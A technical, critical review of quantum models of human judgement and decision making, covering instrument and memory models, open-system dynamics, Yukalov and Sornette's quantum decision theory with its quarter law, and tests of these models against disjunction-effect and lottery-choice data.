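If people do repeat their answers every time, a modeller can keep the projectors for the probabilities and replace state reduction with another rule. An instrument assigns each answer x a map Iₓ that gives both the probability of the answer, Tr(Iₓ(ρ)), and the new state, which is Iₓ(ρ) divided by that probability. State reduction uses the map Iₓ(ρ) = PₓρPₓ, but many other maps give the same probabilities. Davies and Lewis introduced instruments in 1970 to drop the assumption that a repeated measurement always gives the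 same result.

Ozawa and Khrennikov built an instrument model that combines replicability, order effects and the QQ equality. As Busemeyer and colleagues explain, each person in the model starts with a definite belief about both questions and reports it when asked. Answering a question never changes the belief about that question, but may change the belief about the other one. There are three types of people:

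| Type | Effect of answering one question |
|---|---|
| 0 | The belief about the other question stays the same |
| 1 | The belief about the other question becomes the opposite of the answer |
| 2 | The belief about the other question becomes the same as the answer |

Suppose a type 1 person initially trusts both Clinton and Gore. The person says "yes" to whichever question comes first, about Clinton or Gore, and then "no" to the other. This is an order effect, but the person still repeats the first answer when the first question is asked again.

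The QQ equality holds because question order doesn't affect whether a person gives two different answers. Type 1 people always do, type 2 people never do, and type 0 people do only if their initial beliefs differ. Tull and Ozawa report that the model fits the Clinton–Gore poll with an error of 0.75%.

The drawback is that the explanation of order effects now depends on the assumed types. The QQ equality follows only because each type treats the two questions alike. It would fail for people who adjust their view of Gore to match their answer about Clinton but never do the reverse. The projectors for the two questions also commute in this model, so the order effect comes entirely from the way answers change beliefs. Tull and Ozawa point out that the model is equivalent to a deterministic classical one.

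Fuyama and colleagues nevertheless recommend this class of "sharp repeatable non-projective" measurements for judgements that involve memory and conscious thought. "Sharp" means that projectors give the probabilities, and "non-projective" means that the new state follows a different rule. Such measurements can satisfy or violate the QQ equality, so they can fit data that rule out projectors with state reduction, but the equality can no longer test the class as a whole.

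### Remembering the earlier answer

People may repeat an answer because they remember it and want to be consistent. Khrennikov and colleagues anticipate this explanation and ask why memory should matter here but not in experiments that quantum models explain successfully. They also ask why researchers need quantum theory at all if ordinary psychological explanations are acceptable. In response, two later models add memory to the mathematics.

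In Busemeyer's model, when question A is asked again, "judgment based" people form a new opinion, while "memory based" people repeat their earlier answer. The first answers to A and B have the same probabilities as in the ordinary projector model, so the QQ equality still holds. The share of people who keep their answer depends on the mix of the two types. If 80% answer from memory and the rest keep their answer with probability 0.5, the share is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

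This model can describe both people who change their minds and people who don't, but it needs a separate operation for a repeated question because some people are in effect answering a different question from the one the experimenter asked. We also cannot tell from an observed rate of 90% how many people relied on memory, since a different mix of types with different angles between the axes could produce the same rate.

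The new model in Busemeyer and colleagues' 2025 article uses the same instrument for a question whether or not the person has answered it before. The person's state has a belief part and a memory part. For each question, the memory part records "yes", "no" or no answer yet, which gives nine combinations for two questions. If the memory part already contains an answer to the question, the person repeats it. Otherwise the person answers from the belief part, which has different axes for the two questions, and the answer is recorded in the memory part.

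In the luck example, someone who says "yes" to feeling lucky will now repeat that answer after the question about the gamble, with probability 1. But the belief part has moved to one of the gamble's axes, where a fresh judgement about luck would give "yes" only half the time. Busemeyer and colleagues accept that a person may therefore remember agreeing with a statement while now doubting it. This could be tested, since people who forget their first answer should change it more often.

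In its published form, the new model has only two dimensions for beliefs. As in any rank-one model, its predictions for the first two answers must therefore satisfy the reciprocity equations, which most of the survey data violate. Adding memory does not remove this problem. To fit the Clinton–Gore poll, the model needs a larger belief space, which Busemeyer's earlier model allows.

### Decisions that develop over time

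All the models above treat an answer as a single step. Open-system models instead describe how the state changes while a person deliberates under the influence of other information. Asano and colleagues use the Gorini–Kossakowski–Sudarshan–Lindblad (GKSL) equation,

dρ/dt = −i(Hρ − ρH) + Σₖ (LₖρLₖ† − ½Lₖ†Lₖρ − ½ρLₖ†Lₖ).

In their interpretation, the operator H represents the person's internal deliberation and the operators Lₖ represent outside influences, such as new information or social pressure. A decision is a steady state, one that no longer changes.

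When H is diagonal, an influence called dephasing shrinks the off-diagonal entries of the density operator to zero and leaves the diagonal unchanged. It gradually turns the undecided person's state from the earlier example, (0.8, 0.6), into the settled group's state. Other influences, called transitions, also change the diagonal. If people move towards the first option at a rate of 3 and away from it at a rate of 1, the first option's probability approaches 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

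The equation alone does not explain why people repeat their answers, because its steady state still gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The model needs another rule for what happens after a person chooses. If the same transitions continue after someone chooses the first option, the probability of choosing it again falls from 1 towards 0.75. Open-system models therefore suit opinions that drift over time better than answers that people always repeat.

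They also require the modeller to estimate rates, and they assume that future changes depend only on the present state, which Asano and colleagues regard as an approximation. Some starting states never settle. Asano and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study in which fluctuations died away, as in a GKSL simulation, but consider the sample too small to test the slower oscillations they predict.

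### Choosing a representation

A modeller can start with the A–A experiment because it separates uncertain answers from repeatable ones. Order and A–B–A experiments then narrow the choice further.

| Pattern in the data | Simplest quantum representation |
|---|---|
| People repeat their answers, and order has no effect | Commuting projectors |
| People repeat an answer immediately but sometimes change it after another question, and order effects satisfy the QQ equality | Non-commuting projectors |
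| Answers vary even when the same question comes twice in a row | A POVM with the standard rule |
| People always repeat their answers, even after another question, but order has an effect | An instrument with a different rule for the new state, possibly including memory |
| Order effects violate the QQ equality, although nothing else changed the state between the questions | An instrument with a rule other than state reduction |
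| Probabilities change with the time people spend deliberating | Open-system dynamics, with a separate rule for the answer |

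## Adding feelings and uncertainty to the alternatives

In the models described so far, interference appears when an experimenter asks two questions with different axes. In Yukalov and Sornette's theory, it appears within a single choice. It comes from the feelings or uncertain events that accompany each alternative in a prospect, such as hope, worry or a gamble whose result the person does not know. The alternatives themselves keep their orthogonal projectors and do not interfere with one another.

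Yukalov regards this as the main difference between his approach and many other works in quantum cognition, where the alternatives themselves interfere. He argues that a seller would be astonished if a customer asked for a superposition of a banana and an apple. This argument is weak because the other models put the customer's dispositions, not the fruit, in a superposition.

### Building the prospects

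The model uses a space H_A with one axis |Aₙ⟩ for each alternative, and a space H_E with one axis |eⱼ⟩ for each elementary feeling, such as joy or fear. Their tensor product, H_A ⊗ H_E, has one axis |Aₙeⱼ⟩ for each pair of an alternative and a feeling, so two alternatives and two feelings give four dimensions.

Each alternative arouses its own blend of feelings, |zₙ⟩ = Σⱼ aₙⱼ|eⱼ⟩. The prospect has the vector |Aₙzₙ⟩ = |Aₙ⟩ ⊗ |zₙ⟩ and the projector

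P(Aₙzₙ) = |Aₙ⟩⟨Aₙ| ⊗ |zₙ⟩⟨zₙ|.

Yukalov gives the blends length 1 in both his 2021 article and his 2023 review. They need not be perpendicular, because two alternatives can arouse similar feelings. The prospects still exclude one another, because the inner product of two prospect vectors is ⟨Aₘ|Aₙ⟩⟨zₘ|zₙ⟩, and its first factor is zero for different alternatives.

However, the prospect projectors do not add up to the identity. Each has rank one, so two prospects cover only two of the four dimensions. The other two dimensions represent choosing one of the alternatives with a different blend of feelings.

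The usual projector for choosing Aₙ in the combined space is |Aₙ⟩⟨Aₙ| ⊗ 1, which allows any feelings. These projectors add up to the identity, and the probabilities they give contain no interference between feelings. The theory introduces interference by replacing the 1 with |zₙ⟩⟨zₙ|.

### Completeness on average

Since the resolution of unity fails, Yukalov requires the prospect projectors to add up to one on average:

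Tr(ρ Σₙ P(Aₙzₙ)) = 1.

This condition makes the probabilities add up to 1 only in the state ρ, not in every state as the resolution of unity does. If the blends have length 1, the sum of the prospect projectors is itself a projector, and the condition means that the state lies entirely within that projector's subspace. Psychologically, the person has no chance of taking an alternative with any feelings other than the blend attached to it.

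The condition also has to hold each time the state changes. Unitary evolution doesn't guarantee this, although Yukalov writes that it keeps the total at 1 during deliberation. Unitary evolution preserves Tr(ρ), but the total here is the trace of ρ multiplied by an operator other than the identity. If there are two feelings and deliberation rotates the feeling part of the state by 45 degrees while the blends |zₙ⟩ stay fixed, the total falls from 1 to 0.5. To keep it at 1, the blends would have to rotate with the state.

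### The utility and attraction factors

Writing out the Born rule for a prospect gives

p(Aₙzₙ) = Σⱼₖ aₙⱼ* aₙₖ ⟨Aₙeⱼ|ρ|Aₙeₖ⟩,

where the star marks a complex conjugate. The terms with j = k make up the utility factor, and the terms with j ≠ k make up the attraction factor:

fₙ = Σⱼ |aₙⱼ|² ⟨Aₙeⱼ|ρ|Aₙeⱼ⟩,

qₙ = Σⱼ≠ₖ aₙⱼ* aₙₖ ⟨Aₙeⱼ|ρ|Aₙeₖ⟩.

So pₙ = fₙ + qₙ, where fₙ is the utility factor and qₙ is the attraction factor. The utility factor is the probability that would remain if dephasing removed the off-diagonal entries of ρ between different feelings. It cannot be negative, because the diagonal entries of ρ are not negative. The attraction factor can have either sign and is zero if there is only one feeling.

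Yukalov reads f as the rational part of the choice and q as the emotional part. The algebra alone does not support this reading, because f also depends on the feelings through the coefficients aₙⱼ.

The theory needs the utility factors to add up to 1, which Yukalov's 2021 article states as an assumption. Subtracting Σfₙ = 1 from Σpₙ = 1 gives Σqₙ = 0. This is the alternation law, which means that if feelings make one alternative more likely, they must make others less likely by the same total amount.

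| Property | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| pₙ = fₙ + qₙ | Algebra |
| fₙ ≥ 0 and qₙ ≥ −fₙ | Algebra, because ρ has no negative eigenvalues |
| Σpₙ = 1 | Assumption: completeness on average |
| Σfₙ = 1 | Assumption: the utility factors are classical probabilities |
| Σqₙ = 0 | Follows from the two assumptions |
| f measures usefulness and q measures attractiveness | Interpretation |

Ordinary projector models do not need these assumptions. In the example about luck and the gamble, the interference was 0.20 for taking the gamble and −0.20 for declining it. They must add up to zero because the projectors for taking and declining add up to the identity.

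### Why the blends cannot all have length 1

The two assumptions conflict with the choice of unit vectors. Suppose a person can accept a new job or keep the old one, and both alternatives arouse the same mix of excitement and worry, |z⟩ = (1/√2, 1/√2). Let the state be (0.6, 0.8) ⊗ |z⟩. The probabilities are 0.36 for accepting the new job and 0.64 for keeping the old one, so completeness on average holds. But the utility factors are 0.18 and 0.32, which add up to only 0.5. The attraction factors are also 0.18 and 0.32. Because both are positive, the alternation law fails.

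The same thing happens with any other blends of length 1. Completeness on average then forces the feelings in the state to match the blend for each alternative. The diagonal entry for Aₙ with feeling j is therefore pₙ|aₙⱼ|², and

fₙ = pₙ Σⱼ |aₙⱼ|⁴.

The squares |aₙⱼ|² add up to 1, so the fourth powers |aₙⱼ|⁴ add up to less than 1 unless the blend contains only one feeling. The utility factors can therefore add up to 1 only if every attraction factor is zero. In a 2023 review, Yukalov argues that the conditions are consistent because the model has more parameters than equations, but he doesn't count the requirement that Σfₙ = 1.

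Interference becomes possible if the blends can be longer. Yukalov and Sornette (2009), in *Scheme of thinking quantum systems*, do not require prospect vectors to have length 1. In the job example, let all four components of the state be 1/2, and let the blends be (1.6, −0.4) for accepting and (0.8, 0.8) for keeping the old job. Multiplying each coefficient by 1/2 gives the two amplitudes for each alternative:

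| Alternative | Excitement | Worry | f | q | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the new job | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.68 | −0.32 | 0.36 |
| Keep the old job | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

For the new job, f is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and q is 2 × 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.32. All the sums are now correct. The new job is the more useful alternative, but the person is more likely to keep the old one.

However, the prospect operators are no longer projectors. As Yukalov and Sornette note, squaring such an operator multiplies it by the squared length of its vector, which is 1.6² + 0.4² = 2.72 for the new job. After the person accepts the job, state reduction changes the state to that vector, rescaled to length 1. The formula then gives a probability of 2.72 that the person would choose the same prospect again.

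Changing the numbers cannot remove this problem. If no blend is longer than 1, completeness on average confines the state to prospects of length exactly 1, so by the earlier argument there is no interference. Any model of this form that satisfies both assumptions and has interference therefore gives a "probability" above 1 in some other state.

### Uncertain events and POVMs

Instead of feelings, the second space can hold events whose outcome the person does not know. Yukalov and Sornette define an uncertain event, such as "I won or I lost", as a set of possible events Bⱼ with weights |bⱼ|². *Quantum probability and quantum decision making* (2016) places such events at intermediate stages of deliberation, since a final decision must be definite.

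Yukalov and Sornette (2015), in *Positive operator-valued measures in quantum decision theory*, distinguish an uncertain event from an ordinary "or", which corresponds to a sum of projectors. An uncertain event has a single vector, |B⟩ = Σⱼ bⱼ|Bⱼ⟩, and its operator |B⟩⟨B| contains cross terms that can interfere. The prospect vectors need not have length 1, so their operators are generally not projectors. They conclude that the theory needs a POVM, whose operators need only be positive and add up to the identity.

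A POVM would solve the problem with the sums because its probabilities add up to 1 in every state, including the one left by dephasing, where the probabilities are the utility factors. Σfₙ = 1 would then follow mathematically. Without that proof, Yukalov and Sornette justify the condition by Niels Bohr's correspondence principle, the principle that quantum theory should reduce to classical theory when quantum effects vanish.

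The prospect operators in the 2015 article do not form a POVM on the combined space. Every prospect contains the same uncertain event, so the operators add up to 1 ⊗ |B⟩⟨B| instead of the identity. Using different events would not help, because N rank-one operators cannot add up to the identity on a space with more than N dimensions. The modeller would need further operators for the missing dimensions, and these would not correspond to any alternative on the list.

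The article also argues that interference requires an entangled state, one that links the alternatives to the uncertain events. In a product state, each qₙ is the probability of its alternative times the same number, so the qₙ can add up to zero only if that number is zero. This argument holds only when all the prospects share one uncertain event. The job example has a product state, yet it shows interference because the two jobs arouse different feelings. Yukalov's 2023 review accepts that unentangled states can produce interference.

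The review also abandons POVMs. Yukalov objects that they do not determine a unique state after the choice and that an immediately repeated choice may give a different result. Returning to projectors restores reproducibility, but the attraction factors must then again be zero if the utility factors add up to 1.

This difficulty does not affect the theory's numerical predictions, which use only p = f + q and the three sums. Yukalov's later version without Hilbert spaces takes the two-term formula as an axiom. The vectors suggest the theory's form but do not give a consistent derivation of it.

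### The quarter law

The theory needs a value for q to predict anything. Yukalov and Sornette propose that its typical size is 0.25, which they call the quarter law and derive in several ways.

Yukalov and Sornette (2011), in *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement*, start from an action A and an uncertain event with two possible outcomes, X₁ and X₂. The attraction factor is

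q = 2φ √(p(A|X₁) p(X₁) p(A|X₂) p(X₂)),

where φ is the cosine of an unknown angle. With no information about |φ|, they treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 1/2. They also replace each of the four probabilities by 1/2. The size of q is then 2 × 1/2 × √(1/16) = 1/4.

This calculation takes the square root of averages, which differs from the average of square roots. Suppose that p(X₁), p(A|X₁) and p(A|X₂) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that p(X₂) = 1 − p(X₁). The average size of q is then about 0.17 if the cosine of the angle is uniform, and about 0.22 if the angle itself is uniform. The result therefore depends on which quantity is treated as uniform, and quantum theory does not determine that choice.

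The same article gives a more general argument, in which the size of q follows an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. Yukalov and Sornette consider two extreme cases, one where q is always zero and one where all sizes are equally likely, so the average is 1/2. They give the two cases equal weight and obtain an average of 1/4, but a different weighting would give a different value.

Yukalov's 2023 review estimates q from its limits. Since p cannot exceed 1, a positive q lies between 0 and 1 − f. Setting f to its midpoint of 1/2 gives a range from 0 to 1/2, whose midpoint is 1/4. A negative q lies between −f and 0, and the same steps give −1/4.

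All three derivations use averages or midpoints chosen without information. They are reasonable first guesses, but the geometry of projectors does not make 0.25 more likely than 0.2 or 0.3. Yukalov accepts that such numbers cannot be derived from quantum theory alone.

The law describes averages over many people and choices. Yukalov and Sornette expect q to vary between people, and even for one person at different times. The law also needs a correction when it gives a probability below 0 or above 1. If f = 0.9 and the alternative is attractive, adding 0.25 gives 1.15, which Yukalov reduces to 1.

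With more than two alternatives, he ranks them by attractiveness and assumes that their attraction factors are equally spaced, with an average absolute value of 1/4. Three alternatives then have attraction factors of 3/8, 0 and −3/8, and four have 3/8, 1/8, −1/8 and −3/8. The equal spacing is another assumption from outside quantum theory.

### The disjunction effect

The main test case comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, who studied the disjunction effect, a violation of the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage formulated in 1954, a person who prefers A to B when an event happens, and also when it does not happen, should prefer A without knowing whether it happens.

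In Tversky and Shafir's 1992 experiment, participants played a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, and then chose whether to accept a second one. Of those who knew they had won, 69% accepted, as did 59% of those who knew they had lost. When participants did not know the result, only 36% accepted.

By the law of total probability, the last figure should lie between 59% and 69%. With equal chances of winning and losing, it should be

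f = 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.64.

The observed attraction factor for accepting is therefore 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, and the one for refusing is 0.28. Yukalov and Sornette argue that uncertainty makes people reluctant to act, so q should be negative for accepting. The quarter law then predicts 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. The difference from the observed 0.36 is well within the 20% statistical error they consider typical of such experiments.

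The interference formula alone predicts very little here. The attraction factor for refusing cannot exceed 2√(0.155 × 0.205) = 0.357 in magnitude, where 0.155 is the probability of winning and refusing, and 0.205 is the probability of losing and refusing. By the alternation law, the same limit applies to accepting. The model therefore allows any acceptance rate from about 28% to almost 100%. The prediction of 39% comes from the quarter law and the choice of sign.

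The success is also weak evidence for the exact value 0.25. When f is 0.64, the argument from limits implies that a negative q lies between −0.64 and 0. The midpoint of that range, −0.32, gives a predicted acceptance rate of 32%, which is four points below the observed 36%. The standard quarter law gives 39%, which is three points above it.

Yukalov applies the same method to two other experiments by Tversky and Shafir. In one, students decided whether to buy a holiday after an exam. In the other, people played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other.

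| Choice | Rates when the outcome is known | f | Sign of q | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a second gamble | 69% after a win, 59% after a loss | 0.64 | − | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Buy the holiday | 54% after passing, 57% after failing | 0.555 | − | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Cooperate | 16% if the other player cooperated, 3% if not | 0.095 | + | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The observed sizes of q are 0.28, 0.235 and 0.275, so a single value of 0.25 fits all three experiments well. However, these experiments are famous because they showed large departures from the sure-thing principle or from standard game theory. A fair test of an average needs choices that were not chosen for their large effects. When Anton Kühberger and colleagues repeated the two-step gamble in 2001, they did not find the disjunction effect.

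The holiday experiment is also less clear than the table suggests. The students could pay a small fee to postpone the decision until they knew their exam results, and Yukalov counts those who did so as not buying. These students may have waited because the results would help them decide, without being averse to acting.

In all three cases, f comes from the choices of people who knew the outcome. The theory predicts how ignorance changes those choices, but it doesn't predict the 69% and 59% themselves.

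### What fixes the sign

The sign of q matters more than its exact size. If the second gamble were attractive instead of repulsive, the quarter law would predict an acceptance rate of 89% instead of 39%. The theory can therefore predict the rate only if a rule fixes the sign before anyone sees the data.

Yukalov and Sornette (2009) give such a rule in *Physics of risk and uncertainty in quantum decision making*. One prospect is more attractive than another if it involves a more certain gain, a less certain loss, more activity under certainty or less activity under uncertainty. The last condition gives the right sign for the second gamble and the holiday. In their 2011 article, they compare people facing uncertainty to a rabbit that freezes in front of a boa.

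The conditions can conflict. Yukalov and Sornette discuss investors who would sell their shares whichever candidate wins an American presidential election, but who hold them until they know the result. Under uncertainty, the less active alternative is more attractive, which favors holding. But selling before the election secures a known price, so the preference for a more certain gain favors selling. The list gives no order of priority for the conditions.

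It also doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where neither cooperating nor betraying counts as doing nothing. For this game, Yukalov adds another principle, that people find cooperation attractive because human societies evolved to depend on it. This is plausible, but each new principle gives the modeller more freedom to choose the sign that fits the data.

Tversky and Shafir explained their results by people's reasons for accepting the second gamble. People who have won the first can afford to risk some of their winnings, and people who have lost want to recover the loss. People who do not know the result have neither reason, so they refuse. Yukalov and Sornette object that one can find a reason for any choice. For example, someone who has won might refuse to gamble again to keep the winnings. The objection is fair, but it also applies to judgements about which alternative is more attractive.

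The 2011 article also extends the rule to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two traits to be more likely than one of them alone. Yukalov and Sornette use 14 pairs of seemingly unrelated traits, such as "bird watcher" and "truck driver", from a study by Shafir, Smith and Osherson. They treat judging that someone has a trait as an action under uncertainty, so q is negative. Its average is −0.28, again close to the quarter law.

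This number also depends on Yukalov and Sornette's assumption that the main trait has a probability of one half, whether or not the person has the other trait, which makes f = 0.5. People gave the main trait an average probability of 0.22, and the attraction factor q is the difference between that average and f. But unrelated traits need not have a probability of one half. For example, few people are bird watchers, whatever they do for a living. With a lower f, q would be closer to zero.

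A stricter test would set the sign independently, by asking one group of people which alternative feels more attractive and comparing the resulting prediction with another group's choices. Yukalov and Sornette suggest changing the aversion, for instance by distracting people or giving them food or drink, and measuring whether the disjunction effect weakens. They also cite reports that the effect shrinks when experimenters explain the possible outcomes in detail. The constant value of 0.25 does not predict how much the effect should shrink, so this test would need a theory of how q depends on the strength of the feeling. For choices between lotteries, Yukalov replaces people's judgements of attractiveness with a formula that sets the sign from the payoffs and their probabilities.

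## Estimating the two factors from choices between lotteries

To predict how many people will choose each of two lotteries, a modeller needs values for the utility factor f and the attraction factor q. The simplest versions of the theory fix these values in advance, while later versions estimate them from people's choices.

### From payoffs to utility factors

The modeller first gives each lottery a value. Favre, Wittwer and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices*, use the average payoff. Suppose a person can take either a 40% chance of 50 Swiss francs or 10 francs for certain. The averages are 20 and 10 francs, and each lottery's utility factor is its share of the total:

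f(A) = U(A) / (U(A) + U(B)).

This gives 0.67 for the gamble and 0.33 for the certain amount. The psychologist Duncan Luce had proposed the same rule in 1959.

The rule fails for losses. If A loses 30 francs on average and B loses 10, A's share is 0.75, so the worse lottery gets the larger utility factor. Yukalov and Sornette (2018), in *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory*, derive a more general formula, in which f(A) is proportional to f₀(A)exp(βU(A)). Here f₀ is a prior guess, and β measures how strongly people respond to differences in value. If f₀ is proportional to U and β is zero, the formula reduces to Luce's rule. If f₀ is the same for both lotteries, it becomes the logit rule,

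f(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B)))),

which many classical models of choice also use. The derivation looks for the distribution closest to the prior guess that has a given average utility. It comes from information theory and does not involve projectors.

### Predicting choices with the quarter law

The quarter law sets the size of q at 0.25, so the modeller still needs its sign. Favre and colleagues describe a rule that Yukalov and Sornette proposed for lotteries with only gains and similar utility factors. It uses the number

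α = (A's best payoff / B's best payoff) × (B's chance of its worst payoff / A's chance of its worst payoff) − 1.

If α is positive, A is more attractive, and otherwise B is. If B is certain, the second ratio counts as zero, which makes B more attractive.

Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published a well-known set of lottery choices in 1979. Applying Luce's rule, the sign rule and the quarter law to four of them gives these predictions:

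| Lottery A | Lottery B | f(A) | Sign of q(A) | Predicted share choosing A | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,000 for certain | 0.52 | − | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.52 | + | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 45% chance of 6,000 | 90% chance of 3,000 | 0.50 | − | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 0.50 | + | 0.75 | 0.73 |

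The predictions match the majority's choice in all four cases and differ from the observed share by 8 percentage points on average. The first two rows have identical utility factors, so their predictions differ only because of the sign rule.

In their 2018 article, Yukalov and Sornette extend the sign rule to losses and adjust the value of 0.25 according to how ambiguous the set of lotteries is. They report very good agreement with Kahneman and Tversky's results, without any fitted parameters. The predictions are about groups and came decades after the data. The lottery problems also have the same weakness as the disjunction experiments, because Kahneman and Tversky designed them to expose departures from expected utility theory.

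Favre and colleagues tested the quarter law on choices not selected for this purpose. Each of 27 people made 200 choices between a chance of winning 50 francs and a smaller certain amount. Where the two utility factors were equal, q for the gamble was −0.29, close to the predicted −0.25. Over the whole range, the average size of q was 0.17 when they pooled everyone's choices and 0.21 when they first averaged within each person.

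They consider both figures compatible with 0.25, because the standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.05. But a standard deviation describes how much q varies from case to case. The uncertainty of an average is its standard error, which is about 0.01 in both calculations, so the averages are eight and four standard errors below 0.25. Favre and colleagues attribute the gap to an unrepresentative sample. They also found that the quarter law poorly described most of the individuals they examined. One of these individuals seemed to calculate the lotteries' average payoffs and consistently choose the lottery with the higher one.

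Someone who chooses almost entirely by calculation can also appear to follow the quarter law, which is meant to describe feelings. Suppose a person chooses the lottery with the higher average payoff 98% of the time, and the utility factors in the experiment are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average size of q is then 0.23, close to the law's 0.25. This happens because of how Luce's rule sets the utility factors. When the choice is between a 90% chance of 50 francs and 10 francs for certain, the rule gives the gamble a utility factor of only 0.82. If 98% of people take the gamble, the remaining 0.16 goes into the attraction factor, although they may only have noticed that the gamble's average payoff of 45 francs is much more than 10.

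### Preference reversal

Yukalov and Sornette also apply the theory to preference reversal, in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on the other. In one example, lottery A offers an 8/9 chance of winning 4, and lottery B offers a 1/9 chance of winning 40. When asked to choose, 71% of people preferred A, but 67% set a higher selling price for B.

*Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2015) explains this by a change in attraction. The utility factors are 0.44 for A and 0.56 for B in both tasks. When choosing, people find the likelier win attractive, so q(A) is 0.71 − 0.44 = 0.27. When pricing, they find the larger prize attractive, and q(A) is 0.33 − 0.44 = −0.11. An eye-tracking study by Kim and colleagues supports this change of focus, since people looked more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when selling.

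The article gives a criterion for when a reversal occurs:

2q(A) when pricing < f(B) − f(A) < 2q(A) when choosing.

All 16 reversals that Yukalov and Sornette take from a 1990 study by Tversky, Paul Slovic and Kahneman satisfy it. However, they could not have failed to. Yukalov and Sornette calculate q as p − f, and since f(B) = 1 − f(A), the criterion simplifies to

p(A) when pricing < 1/2 < p(A) when choosing.

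This only restates that most people chose A and most people priced B higher.

The quarter law makes the explanation testable, because it predicts p(A) = f(A) + 0.25 for choosing and f(A) − 0.25 for pricing. Across the 16 pairs, the predictions miss by an average of 6 percentage points for choosing and 14 for pricing. The utility factor alone does slightly better for pricing, missing by an average of 12 points. Yukalov and Sornette conclude that people price lotteries more rationally than they choose between them. That may be true, but the size of q then depends on the task in a way the quarter law does not predict.

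The size of the prizes matters too. In one pair, A offers an 81% chance of 2 and B a 19% chance of 9. Another pair has the same probabilities, but the prizes are 25 times larger. Luce's rule gives both pairs the same utility factors, which Yukalov and Sornette consider an advantage because the choice of currency then makes no difference. But the share of people who priced A higher rose from 22% to 48% with the larger prizes, and a model with fixed f and q cannot account for this.

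### Fitting both factors to a lottery pair

A modeller can instead estimate q from data. Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues did this in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), which first circulated in 2016 under Vincent's name. They used an experiment from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, in which 142 people chose one lottery from each of 91 pairs, with payoffs from −100 to 100. About two weeks later, the same people chose again from the same pairs.

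In one pair of lotteries, A gives a 34% chance of losing 95 and a 66% chance of losing 8, while B gives a 93% chance of losing 42 and a 7% chance of losing 30. Kovalenko and colleagues value the lotteries with cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people distort payoffs and probabilities. A gain of x is worth x^α, and a loss of x is worth −λx^α, where λ measures loss aversion. A probability p has the weight w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ). If both outcomes are losses and the larger has probability p, the larger gets the weight w(p) and the smaller gets 1 − w(p).

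The estimates for the whole group are α = 0.69, λ = 1.02, δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.63, which give:

| | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the larger loss | −23.6 | −13.4 |
| Value of the smaller loss | −4.3 | −10.7 |
| Weight of the larger loss | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Value of the lottery | −11.9 | −13.0 |

A is better by 1.13 before rounding. The logit rule, with an estimated steepness of 0.37, turns this difference into a utility factor of f(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.37 × 1.13)) = 0.60.

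For the attraction factor, Kovalenko and colleagues use a second utility function, 1 − exp(−η(100 + x)), where 100 is the money each participant started with. Let R be a lottery's average utility on this scale. The attraction factor is

q(A) = min(f(A), f(B)) × tanh(a(R(A) − R(B))),

where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. With the estimate η = 0.05, R is 0.73 for A and 0.95 for B, because losing 95 would leave the person with almost nothing. With a = 1.47, the attraction factor is 0.40 × tanh(−0.32) = −0.12.

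The predicted probability of choosing A is therefore 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48. This fits the data well, since the majority preferred one lottery in the first session and the other in the second. Cumulative prospect theory with the logit rule and no attraction factor gives 0.59 with its own best-fitting parameters.

The attraction factor has a visible effect on this pair because one of the payoffs is a loss close to the maximum. When all payoffs are gains, the second utility function is almost flat. For example, q is smaller than 0.0001 for a choice between a lottery paying 88 or 78 and one paying 53 or 91. The estimated attraction factor thus represents an aversion to large losses, and for many lotteries it is far from 0.25.

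Kovalenko and colleagues estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood. In the pair above, the model assigns probability 0.48 to each choice of A and 0.52 to each choice of B. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all people and pairs, and the estimates are the parameter values found by a numerical search to make it largest. For a single person, one changed answer can shift the estimates considerably. The individual estimates therefore give extra weight to parameter values that are common in the group, and a and η keep their group values.

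### Gains in fit and in prediction

Kovalenko and colleagues estimated the parameters from the first session and used them to predict the second:

| Measure | Model | First session (fit) | Second session (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group: sum of squared errors over the 91 pairs | Without q | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | With q | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Individuals: choices the model gets right | Without q | 76% | 73% |
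| | With q | 77% | 74% |

For the group, the typical error in the second session fell from about 9 percentage points to 8. The squared error fell most for pairs with only losses, from 0.26 to 0.13, and hardly changed for pairs with only gains. The improvement in fit remained statistically significant after correcting for the two extra parameters, a and η. For individuals, the improvement was one percentage point, or about one choice in 91.

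The second session involved the same people and the same lotteries, so it did not test whether the model can predict choices between new lotteries. People changed about 29% of their answers between sessions, so copying each person's earlier answers would predict about 71% of the later ones. The model with an attraction factor does only three percentage points better.

Kovalenko and colleagues see these changed answers as support for the theory's claim that choice is inherently probabilistic. If everyone chooses A with probability p in each session, a fraction 2p(1 − p) should switch, which is 48% for p = 0.6. The formula follows the data fairly well without any fitting, although it predicts too many switches. The fit improves when they divide people into a larger group that usually sides with the majority and a smaller group that often does not. But the formula follows from ordinary probability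 theory for any model with independent random choices, including the rival model without q.

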